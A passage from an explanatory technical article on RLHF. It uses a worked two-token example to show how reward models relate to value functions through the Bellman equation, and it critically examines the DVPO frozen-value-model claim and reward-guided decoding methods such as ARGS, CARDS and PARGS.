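# Turning a fixed reward model into a value function: the offline Bellman conversion and its error bounds

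## Rewards, values and the Bellman equation in text generation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and label the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those labels. This network takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers then train the language model to write answers that get high rewards. The reward model usually stays fixed during this last stage, but a second network, called the value function or critic, is also trained. It takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward that the finished answer will get.

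A reward model scores a finished answer, whoever wrote it, while a value function predicts the score an unfinished answer will get once a particular language model completes it. The value function's prediction therefore depends on that language model as well as on the text. The two networks are easy to confuse because they often share an architecture and even their starting weights.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give the usual training loss for a reward model $R$. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, it is

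$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss where it was, so the zero point is a matter of convention, and in this reproduction the developers shifted the scores until human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

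### A response as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The standard way to describe such a problem in reinforcement learning is as a Markov decision process, which Han and Hu (2026) define for text in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and appending it to $s_t$ gives the next state $s_{t+1}$. Generation stops at a special end-of-sequence token or at a maximum length, the horizon $H$.

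In most uses of reinforcement learning, the environment is partly random. For example, a block may slip when a robot pushes it. In text generation, the only randomness is in the choice of token, so *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) writes the transition as a distribution with all its mass on a single point. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that it writes token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. When training uses stored responses, there is also a data policy $\mu$, which is whatever produced those responses, perhaps an older version of the same model or a mixture of several others. The section on coverage below discusses how much of what $\pi$ would write also appears in the data from $\mu$.

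In RLHF, the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ is normally a terminal reward, which is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the score of the whole response. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the step reward that RLHF code generally uses, which also includes a small penalty at every token for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Without that penalty, the reward is just the final score.

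One can also treat the whole response as a single action, which *CPGD* (2025) calls the response-level process. This process has no partial responses, so the prompt is the only point at which a value function has anything to forecast. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note the oddity that developers using standard RLHF fit the reward model at the response level but run the value function and training updates at the token level. They therefore need a way to pass the score from the end of the response back to the earlier tokens.

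### Value and advantage

For a response with $T$ tokens, the return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r(s_k,a_k),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With a terminal reward the sum collapses to $\gamma^{T-t}$ times the final score. A discount slightly below 1 can therefore do a lot of damage in long texts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the return at the first token of a 500-token response is about 0.7 per cent of the score. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, note that text generation can safely use $\gamma = 1$ because every response ends, and RLHF code commonly does so.

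Three functions follow from the return, all of them tied to a named policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big(G_t \mid s_t = s\big), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big(G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\big),$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V$ is the expected return from a prefix when the policy $\pi$ writes the rest. The action-value $Q$ is the same expectation given the next token, and the advantage $A$ is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. With a terminal reward and $\gamma = 1$, $V^\pi(s)$ is the average final score of $\pi$'s possible completions of the text $s$, weighted by their probability under $\pi$.

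### A two-token example

A small example has one prompt and responses of exactly two tokens, each either a or b. The data policy $\mu$ picks each token by a fair coin toss.

| Response | True reward | Probability under the data policy |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The values of the two possible prefixes under $\mu$ are averages of two rewards each:

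$$V^\mu(\text{a}) = \tfrac12 (1) + \tfrac12 (0) = 0.5, \qquad V^\mu(\text{b}) = \tfrac12 (0.9) + \tfrac12 (0.7) = 0.8.$$

The prompt alone has a value of 0.65, halfway between the values after a and after b. Under the data policy, choosing a as the first token therefore has an advantage of −0.15, and choosing b has an advantage of +0.15. Someone choosing the first token by its advantage would write b.

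Yet the best response is aa, which has a reward of 1 and starts with a. The 0.5 is the correct expected reward after an a if a coin toss picks the second token, because the toss picks the wrong token half the time. Always following a with another a would give a reward of 1.

Suppose a policy picks a as its second token with probability $p$, whatever the first token was. Then prefix a has value $p$ and prefix b has value $0.7 + 0.2p$, so a has the higher value once $p$ exceeds 0.875. The ranking of the two prefixes therefore depends on the policy, even though all four rewards are fixed.

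### The Bellman equation

Averaging over every possible ending works for four responses and is hopeless for real ones. The Bellman equation gets the same numbers by relating each step to the one after it. For a fixed policy,

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q^\pi(s_{t+1},a'),$$

with the sum equal to zero once the response has ended. In a general decision process the right-hand side would also average over possible next states. Here there is only one.

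In the example, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. The text ends after the second token, so the four action-values at that step are the rewards 1, 0, 0.9 and 0.7. At the first step the immediate reward is zero, so each action-value is the average of the action-values that follow it, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This again gives 0.5 and 0.8.

The Bellman equation is useful because $Q^\pi$ is the only function that satisfies it. Jiang and Xie (2025) state this property for a discount $\gamma$ below 1 in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from stored data. In that setting, one can start from any guess, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ this bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks, but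 the iteration still reaches $Q^\pi$ because the text has finite length. The values at the final tokens are correct after the first round, those one token earlier after the second, and all values after at most $H$ rounds.

Two relatives of the equation appear often in the literature. The optimal form replaces the policy's average by the best available next token,

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a').$$

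The KL-regularised form, which Clavier and colleagues state for language models, belongs to an objective that charges the policy for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the charge is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), with a coefficient $\beta$ for its strength:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, \beta \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s_{t+1}) \exp\!\big(Q(s_{t+1},a')/\beta\big).$$

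*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) observes that this last form contains the other two as limits. It approaches the plain average under the reference policy as $\beta$ becomes very large, and the maximum as $\beta$ approaches zero. In the example, the optimal form gives 1 for a first token a and 0.9 for b. With the coin-tossing policy as the reference, $\beta = 1$ gives 0.62 for a and 0.80 for b, so b still has the higher value. At $\beta = 0.1$ the values are 0.93 and 0.84, so a is higher. The order changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.27.

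So the same four rewards can lead to different conclusions about the first token, depending on which equation one solves and for which policy.

### The critic in PPO

REINFORCE, the simplest learning rule, needs only the reward model's score for each finished response. It samples a response and changes the probability of each of its tokens in proportion to that score. On average this moves the policy in the right direction, but individual samples are very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from the actual score. Han and Hu give a short proof that any baseline independent of the sampled response leaves the expected update unchanged.

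A single baseline for the whole response still gives all of its tokens the same credit. The reward for the response aa exceeds the prompt's value by 0.35, so both tokens get +0.35. Under the data policy, the advantages are instead −0.15 for the first a and +0.5 for the second, which also add up to 0.35. With a terminal reward and no discount, the advantages always sum to the response's reward minus the prompt's value, because each advantage is the change in value from one prefix to the next and the intermediate values cancel.

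Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, works with advantages at the level of tokens, and for that it needs a value for every prefix. It gets them from the critic, a second network that trains alongside the policy. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, give the critic's loss, which is the squared difference between its prediction at each prefix and a target return $\hat G_t$:

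$$\big(V_\psi(x, y_{<t}) - \hat G_t\big)^2.$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the critic's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before step $t$. In the simplest case, the target is the reward model's score for the finished response; common variants blend in the critic's own predictions for later prefixes. The critic therefore never receives the average itself as a target. In the two-token example, prefix a would have a target of 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, and the single prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.5.

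The critic is often initialised as a copy of the reward model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues did this, following earlier work at OpenAI. Their reward model's loss applied only to the score at the end-of-sequence token, and its scores at earlier tokens were almost always negative. The new critic starts with those same scores, and training on returns then makes it predict the end-of-response result at every token.

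PPO needs a lot of memory because it uses four large models (policy, reward model, critic and reference model). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, reports that the critic roughly doubles the memory a run needs. A bad critic also spoils the advantages computed from it. One recurring fault, which *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls value flattening, is that the critic gives nearly the same value to every prefix of a response. The paper attributes this partly to the training target, since all the prefixes of a response share one final score and the loss therefore favours similar predictions for them.

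Some methods therefore do without the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, but this again assigns a single level of credit to the whole response. *VinePPO* (2024) keeps separate credit for parts of the response. Because a language model can continue from any prefix, it samples a few continuations, scores them and averages the scores. This estimate of $V$ is unbiased, but every prefix requires extra generation. Other methods keep the critic. *T1* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, uses a separate full-size critic and trains it for a whole pass over a training set before the first policy update.

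Besta and colleagues explain why PPO freezes the reward model but keeps training the critic. A fixed reward model gives the policy a stable target, whereas the critic estimates the reward the current policy will receive, so it has to change with each policy update. But the critic learns only from the policy's samples and the reward model's scores for them, and no new human judgement enters after the reward model is finished. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, that fitting a reward model and then a critic is equivalent to pretraining a value model directly. Their conclusion raises the question of whether a fixed reward model already determines the value.

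## The claim that reward training and value training are equivalent

Huang and colleagues start from the premises that a policy update needs values for unfinished responses and that no new preference labels arrive while the policy trains. They conclude that training a critic alongside the policy is redundant, and that developers could instead fit a value model to the preference data at the start and keep it fixed.

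The point about labels is true whenever the reward model stays fixed. It would be false if raters kept judging new responses, or if a program checked each answer to a maths problem. But the conclusion doesn't follow from this point alone, because a value depends on both what people prefer and how the policy writes, and training changes how the policy writes.

### The frozen value model

The method is called decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO). Its value model learns by temporal-difference regression, which fits the prediction at each token to the reward at that token plus the model's own prediction at the next one. In its standard form, the loss at step $t$ of a stored response is

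$$\Big(Q_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \big(r_t + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\psi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $\psi$ stands for the value model's weights and $\bar\psi$ for a copy of them that the update treats as constant. At the last token, the target is just the reward.

The next token $a_{t+1}$ in this loss comes from the stored response. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is therefore lowest at $Q^\mu$, the action-value under whatever policy produced the data. In the two-token example, the value model would learn 0.5 for a first token a, which is correct for a policy that chooses between the two second tokens with equal probability and wrong for most others.

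Huang and colleagues train on responses from several policies so that one "global" value model can later act as critic for many policies, but mixing the data does not remove the dependence on the policy. Suppose half of the stored responses come from the coin-tossing policy and half from a policy that tosses a coin for the first token but always writes *a* second. The regression then gives a first token *a* the value 0.75, while its true value is 0.5 under the first policy and 1 under the second.

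After this pretraining, they freeze the value model and train only the policy, using the frozen model's predictions in place of PPO's critic. Without the reward model, a run needs three large models in memory instead of four. To illustrate the feedback, they show the value model's output for two answers to the question of whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia. The word "not" in the answer that denies Beijing is an island gets 0.21, while "is" and "an" in the answer that accepts the premise get −0.62 and −0.48.

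The pipeline can still include a reward model. In one of their set-ups, an existing reward model, UltraRM, labelled the data used to train the value model. This is close to a literal reward-to-value conversion, done before policy training instead of during it.

### What the lemma assumes

The theoretical support for freezing the value model is Lemma 3.1. It has three assumptions:

- A reward model $R$ differs from the true reward $r$ by at most $\varepsilon_R$.
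- A value model $Q_\psi$ differs from the true action-value $Q^\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon_Q$.
- Policy training brings in no new reward feedback, so both models stay as they are.

The conclusion concerns the policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights $\theta$ raises the expected reward fastest. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ and no discount, it is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; Q^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

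According to the lemma, the gradients computed from the reward model and the value model differ by at most $\kappa(\varepsilon_R, \varepsilon_Q)$. Huang and colleagues give no formula for $\kappa$. The bound is useful only if $\kappa$ goes to zero as the two errors do and does not grow too fast with response length. The section on training a policy against a fixed value function derives an explicit form.

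The assumption about the reward model is stronger than it may look. Preference labels don't determine the zero point of the scores, so one has to choose it for each prompt before the distance between $R(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)$ means anything. When $\gamma = 1$, this choice doesn't affect the gradient, because adding a constant to every final score for a prompt shifts all the values for that prompt equally and doesn't change the advantages. A more serious problem is that $\varepsilon_R$ is a maximum error, while developers usually measure how often a reward model ranks held-out pairs correctly. A model can do well on that test and still be badly wrong about a few responses that the policy later learns to produce.

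### What the proof establishes

The proof, in Appendix B, begins with the reward-to-value conversion. It replaces the true reward in the Bellman equation with the reward model and solves for an action-value, written here as $Q_R$, on the stored data. The appendix gives the error of $Q_R$ as $\varepsilon_{R2Q}$ and justifies it by "standard offline RL assumptions". These would have to include coverage, meaning that the stored responses contain enough of what the policy of interest would write. The appendix does not specify how much coverage is enough or compute $\varepsilon_{R2Q}$ from $\varepsilon_R$.

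The proof then goes in the other direction. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward that a value model implies,

$$r_Q(s_t,a_t) = Q_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q_\psi(s_{t+1},a'),$$

again with an error, $\varepsilon_{V2R}$, that has a name but no formula.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), an earlier paper on learning from preferences without a reward model, has a cleaner version of both conversions. It shows that, for a fixed policy, the rearranged Bellman equation pairs each reward function with exactly one action-value function, because only the reward can then change $Q$. The paper uses this to train $Q$ directly on preference labels. It computes the rewards that the current $Q$ implies, puts them into the usual preference model, and checks whether the preferred behaviour scores higher. However, the correspondence is between exact functions,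 so a small error in one could still become a large error in the other.

In its last step, the Appendix B proof compares the gradients. If $Q_R$ is within $\varepsilon_{R2Q}$ of the true action-value and $Q_\psi$ is within $\varepsilon_Q$ of it, then

$$|Q_R(s,a) - Q_\psi(s,a)| \le \varepsilon_{R2Q} + \varepsilon_Q,$$

and two action-values this close give similar gradients, provided that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is bounded.

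This step is sound, but it relies on the lemma's assumption that the value model is accurate. The reward-to-value conversion was supposed to show that an accurate reward model can be turned into an accurate value function. With the value model's accuracy assumed, the lemma only has to prove that two good approximations of the same function are close to each other, which would be true of any accurate value model, including one trained on unrelated data without a reward model. A proof of the stronger claim would start from $\varepsilon_R$ and a description of the stored data, and derive a bound on $\varepsilon_Q$.

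### Which policy the value belongs to

The lemma does not specify the policy $\pi$, but the gradient in the proof is for $\pi_\theta$, which changes with every update. The true action-value $Q^{\pi_\theta}$ also changes, but a frozen model's estimates do not.

The two-token example shows how fast the error can grow. Suppose the frozen model contains the exact action-values of the coin-tossing data policy, so $\varepsilon_Q$ is zero when training begins. After some training, the policy chooses a as its second token with probability 0.9. The true value of prefix a is now 0.9 and that of prefix b is 0.88, but the frozen model still gives 0.5 and 0.8. Its error at prefix a has grown from 0 to 0.4, and it ranks the two prefixes in the wrong order. This happens even though the reward of every response has not changed and the model's values for the final tokens are still exact.

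For the lemma to hold throughout training, $\varepsilon_Q$ must therefore bound the error for every policy that training produces. A small $\varepsilon_Q$ for the first policy is not enough unless later policies stay close to it. One could also give the value model a description of the current policy, such as samples of its responses, as an extra input. The model would then have to learn from data on enough different policies to predict the values of new ones.

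The paper also describes the conversion inconsistently. The main text refers to value iteration, which solves the Bellman optimality equation, but the appendix refers to policy evaluation, which solves the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. In the two-token example, a critic from value iteration would favour a as the first token, while a critic that evaluates the data policy would favour b. *Inverse Preference Learning* avoids this confusion by treating the fixed-policy and optimal cases separately.

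### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Readers could disagree about the claim largely because "equivalent" can mean at least three things here: that value training adds no new information, that the two kinds of training give equal numbers, or that they lead to equally good policies.

The claim about information is almost trivially true. It follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem according to which processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), a study of why reinforcement learning helps in fine-tuning, applies the theorem to RLHF. A reward model can at best keep the information in the preference data, and sampling more responses from the policy cannot create any. If $D$ is the preference data and $V$ is a critic trained on the reward model's scores, then, leaving aside what the networks knew from their original pretraining,

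$$I(r;V) \le I(r;R) \le I(r;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells us about another. This would be just as true of a critic that gives zero for every prefix. The inequality sets an upper limit on what a critic can know about human preferences and provides no assurance that it gets anywhere near that limit.

It also covers only information about the reward. A value depends on the policy too, and the responses generated during training provide information about the policy. In the example, these responses are enough to establish, without any new label, that the policy now writes a as its second token 90 per cent of the time. A critic that isn't trained on them will keep the old value for prefix a. So "no new reward signals" correctly describes RLHF, but the critic's training is still not redundant.

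Reward training and value training are numerically equivalent if the converted reward model gives the same action-values as a value model trained directly. The lemma's error terms concern this equality. The one-to-one correspondence shows that it holds for exact functions with one fixed policy and full coverage. For learned functions, it depends on how well each model fits and how each behaves where data are scarce. Two networks trained on the same labels with different losses will generally make different errors.

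For the training outcomes to be equal as well, the policy has to end up the same, or at least earn an equally high reward. This can fail even when the critic's information is complete and its values are exactly right for the data policy. Suppose the critic exactly equals $Q^\mu$ and stays frozen. A policy that always chooses the token with the highest action-value will write b first (0.8 against 0.5) and then a. The resulting response, ba, has a reward of 0.9, while the best response, aa, has a reward of 1.

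*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives another reason not to assume that training methods will perform equally well because they use the same information. The paper shows that offline and online fine-tuning from preferences have the same optima if the policies and reward models come from the same class of functions. But it also presents evidence that training a reward model first and then a policy can be easier when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. The reward model then has a simple function to learn from the labels, and reinforcement learning uses it to find the more complicated policy. The paper compares this two-stage method with learning a policy directly and does not test value models. A similar difficulty seems likely for value models, though, because valuing a half-written proof requires predicting how the policy will finish it, which may be much harder than checking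 the finished proof.

The authors' wording of the claim has changed between versions in line with this distinction. In the conclusion of the February 2025 version, they wrote that their analysis proves the "functional equivalence" of reward and value models when there is no new reward feedback. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they instead call the two routes "informationally equivalent", which is easier to defend. However, they still conclude that a frozen value model can serve as a universal critic. That conclusion requires the two routes to produce equal training outcomes, and for this the authors rely on experiments in which they report that DVPO matches or beats standard RLHF methods.

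### Limitations the authors concede

The 2025 version restricts its theoretical claim to training without new reward feedback and names the accuracy of the value model as the main thing left to improve. On held-out pairs, the model's average value over the tokens of a response was higher for the better response in 64.5 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50, which leaves room for improvement. This figure measures ranking and not the size of the errors, so it does not determine $\varepsilon_Q$, but it gives little reason to assume that $\varepsilon_Q$ is small.

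The paper also cautions that its experiments starting from base models had little data at each stage, so they looked at relative improvement rather than absolute performance. None of these concessions addresses the policy moving away from the data. Later work with frozen critics does make some adjustment before policy training starts. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes the pretrained critic, calibrates its output once against a small sample of generated responses, and then trains the policy against it.

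## When a reward model can be read as a value without conversion

DVPO trains a separate value model, and the appendix to its paper converts a reward model by solving the Bellman equation. Neither step would be necessary if the reward model's score for an unfinished response were already a value. A reward model can score any prefix, but the meaning of the score depends on the model's training.

### Complete responses

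No reward follows the last token, so the Bellman equation reduces to $Q^\pi(s_T,a_T) = r(s_T,a_T)$. With a terminal reward, the reward model's score for a complete response therefore estimates the action-value of the last token, and the error in that estimate is the reward model's error. This is true for every policy because there are no tokens left to generate.

The same holds if one treats the whole response as a single action, since the action-value $Q^\pi(x,y)$ then equals the reward $r(x,y)$. But the value of the prompt, $V^\pi(x)$, is still an average of the reward over the responses that $\pi$ would write.

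### Regression on the final score

Suppose that developers take complete responses from a data policy $\mu$ and train a network $f$ to predict the final score $R$ from every prefix, using squared error. For a given prefix $s$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f(s)-R)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(f(s) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\mu(R \mid s).$$

Only the first term depends on $f$, and it is zero when $f(s) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R \mid s]$. With no discount, this expectation is $V^\mu(s)$, the data policy's value for the reward $R$. A model trained this way needs no conversion.

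Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, applied this argument to maths problems. They sampled many solutions to each question from a language model and labelled every token in a solution 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Other researchers had already used such labels to train outcome reward models, which check finished solutions. Yu and colleagues showed that, for an unfinished solution, the best prediction under squared error is the probability that the final answer will be correct. The network's output is therefore a value until the solution includes an answer, and a reward after that.

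Some recent work calls this kind of value a "reward". A process reward scores each step of a solution, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines that score as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. Other process rewards measure only whether the steps so far are correct.

The difference between a correct step and a helpful one matters in Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A first step can be correct arithmetic and still leave three numbers that cannot make 24. Yu and colleagues compared labels for whether a step was correct with labels for whether it was both correct and helpful in reaching the answer. The two labels matched in 56.9 per cent of cases in Game of 24 and 98.6 per cent in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model trained on step correctness failed to guide the search in Game of 24 but did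 about as well as the value model on GSM8K.

Yu and colleagues also compared choosing among finished solutions with using the value model to choose steps during generation. With the language model Llama 2 7B and 20 sampled solutions, guidance during generation raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.7 per cent on Game of 24 and from 65.5 to 69.0 per cent on GSM8K. With 100 samples the gains fell to 3.0 and 1.9 points, and another model, Mistral 7B, showed no gain on GSM8K. These are 2023 results from small models, and they slightly favour guided search because Yu and colleagues reported the best of several settings for the number of partial solutions kept at each step.

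The value in these experiments predicts how likely the model that wrote the training solutions is to succeed from a given prefix. Guided search chooses better steps than that model would, so the prefix's actual chance of success can be higher than predicted.

### Models trained only on complete responses

The preference loss for an ordinary RLHF reward model compares two complete responses and does not constrain the scores of prefixes. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model can minimise this loss and still give any score to an unfinished response. They write a response's score as a sum of per-token contributions and note that the preference data determine only the total. A model that gives every prefix 0 and adds the whole score at the last token has the same loss as one that reaches the same total gradually.

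They target reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and uses a reward model to steer its choice of tokens. One such method, ARGS, uses the reward model to score the text so far with each candidate token appended, then adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability. With the reward model that gives every prefix 0, ARGS would have no effect until the last token.

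The theorem concerns only what the loss determines, and a trained network may do better. The network uses the same weights for prefixes and complete responses, so some of what it learns about one probably carries over to the other. To measure how much, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, cut both to the same length and checked whether the reward model still ranked the preferred one higher. It did so in 57 per cent of cases at 5 tokens and 60 per cent at 50 tokens, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising. The reward model's ranking matched theirs in 43 to 50 per cent of cases for partial summaries and 80 per cent for complete ones, but this is weak evidence because there were only about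 ten examples at each length.

Even a perfect value function would score below 100 per cent, because five tokens into a response, most of what will decide the comparison is unwritten. The 57 per cent is therefore a better result than it appears. Xie and colleagues nevertheless treat 100 per cent as the ideal. They want reward models to have "score consistency", meaning that if one response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must also score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that such a model can guide a language model to the best response.

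In the two-token example, however, score consistency prevents prefix scores from guiding the search. Prefix a must score at least as high as b because aa has a higher reward than ba, and b must score at least as high as a because bb has a higher reward than ab. The two prefixes therefore tie, and whether the search finds aa depends on how it breaks the tie.

### Prefixes that end at a natural break

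Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, defend the use of raw scores for some prefixes. They argue that ordinary reward models remain accurate when a prefix ends at a natural break in meaning, and that at such points

$$R(x,y_{<t}) \approx V^{\pi_{\text{base}}}(x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the language model that writes the text. Their method, CARDS, finds the breaks from the model's uncertainty about the next token. High uncertainty suggests that a new unit of meaning is about to start, so CARDS ends the segment there. It then scores the whole text so far and either keeps the new segment or samples another.

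It makes sense to avoid scoring text in the middle of a word or phrase. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that the score also depends on how well-formed the text is, so an incomplete word can lower the score of a good response. A value function would not have this problem, because it accounts for the policy finishing the word.

Li and colleagues found that, on HH-RLHF, the reward model ranked responses cut at these breaks almost as accurately as complete ones. The scores at the breaks also correlated strongly with the final scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, in a test on 50 prompts, this correlation rose steadily over the response even with fixed-size blocks. But the correlation would probably rise for almost any score based on the text, because a longer prefix contains more of the final text.

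Neither accuracy nor correlation shows that the score equals the value. Doubling every score or adding 10 to it would leave both unchanged, whereas a value has to match the average final score. Li and colleagues also observe that longer prefixes tend to get higher scores, which counts against their approximation. With a terminal reward and no discount, the values of unfinished responses satisfy

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi}\big[V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big],$$

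so if $\pi$ itself writes the responses, their average value cannot rise with length. It could rise if the responses came from a better writer than $\pi$. Otherwise, an upward trend means that the raw score is not the value.

Li and colleagues also argue that the approximation is natural because developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning the base model. This argument is weak because the preference loss does not train the reward model to predict how the base model would continue a text. A more direct test would be to sample many continuations of a prefix, average their final scores and compare that average with the prefix's raw score.

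A score can still be useful for search without being a value. With a Llama 7B model, CARDS took 76 minutes to produce 100 responses, while generating 20 complete responses to each prompt and picking the best took 235 minutes. GPT-4 also gave the CARDS responses a higher average rating, 6.28 against 5.80. With Mistral 7B, the average reward was 12.49 for CARDS and 8.85 for ARGS, but GPT-4's ratings were almost the same (7.65 and 7.57). The ratings are better evidence than the rewards, because the reward model that calculated the rewards also guided the search.

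### Prefixes that inherit a label

Rashid and colleagues propose to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a preference pair after $i$ tokens and assume that the prefix of the preferred response is also the preferred prefix. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c^{1:i}) - R(x,y_r^{1:i})\big).$$

Their Lemma 2 says that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training gives

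$$\sigma\big(R(x,y_1^{1:i}) - R(x,y_2^{1:j})\big) = P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1^{1:i}, y_2^{1:j}\big).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that a response with the first prefix beats a response with the second in the preference data. According to the proof, minimising the loss also minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and actual preference probabilities, which is zero when the two match.

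Like a value, this score depends on how the data policy finishes the text. But it measures how often a prefix leads to a win, not the size of the win. Suppose raters always prefer the response with the higher reward, and the data policy picks a as its second token with probability 0.6. Responses that start with a then beat those that start with b 60 per cent of the time, because aa beats both ba and bb, while ab loses to both. Prefix a therefore gets the higher score, even though its mean reward is 0.6, compared with 0.82 for prefix b.

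The score can be close to a value when raters are less decisive. If they prefer one response to another with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, a's score is 0.20 below b's, while the difference in value is 0.22. The two are similar because $\sigma$ is nearly a straight line for small differences in reward.

The lemma also assumes that a single score per prefix can represent the preferences between prefixes, which a more flexible network cannot guarantee. Responses from prefix A may usually beat those from prefix B, those from B may usually beat those from C, and those from C may usually beat those from A. No single score per prefix can represent this cycle. In addition, the loss compares only prefixes of equal length, so adding a different constant to the scores at each length leaves it unchanged. This doesn't affect the choice of next token, but it makes comparisons between shorter and longer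 prefixes meaningless.

Rashid and colleagues then derive the policy that results from multiplying each token's probability under the reference model by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Their Theorem 3 gives it as

$$\pi(y^i \mid x,y^{1:i-1}) \propto \frac{\pi_i(y^{1:i} \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy that RLHF would produce if it treated prefixes of length $i$ as complete responses. The numerator and denominator come from different policies, so the result generally differs from ordinary RLHF on complete responses. To match ordinary RLHF, the score would have to be the action-value from the KL-regularised Bellman equation. Calculating that exactly requires a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

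In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that chooses each token with equal probability, a policy trained with ordinary RLHF would choose $a$ as the first token with probability 0.71. With inherited labels from raters who always prefer the higher reward, that probability would stay at 0.5, because each prefix wins half of its comparisons.

The experiments with inherited labels had mixed results. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues tested their method, PARGS, on GPT-2 Large's summaries of Reddit posts. When both methods always chose the highest-scoring token, a separate reward model gave PARGS an average reward of 2.06 and ARGS 1.57. PARGS reached 2.36 when it sampled tokens instead, close to the 2.41 of a model trained with PPO. Controlled decoding, which learns a value function from the base model's own samples, got only 0.32, so the value function's clearer theoretical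 meaning did not lead to better summaries here. On HH-RLHF dialogues, the difference between PARGS and ARGS was not statistically significant.

Xie and colleagues got worse results from inherited labels alone. In six of the eight HH-RLHF comparisons where the search scored unfinished text, the average reward was lower than with the original reward model, and some responses were disconnected, repeated words. They then removed prefix pairs whose inherited label conflicted with a reference reward model, and gave more weight to the remaining pairs on which that model was confident. This raised the average reward above the original model's in all eight comparisons, though many of the differences were small compared with the spread of the results.

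### Mean and best-case values

One can also train a model to score a prefix by the best response it could still lead to. The model learns the scores of complete responses from preferences as usual, and for every unfinished response training enforces the condition

$$U(x,y^{1:i}) = \max_{v}\, U(x,y^{1:i},v),$$

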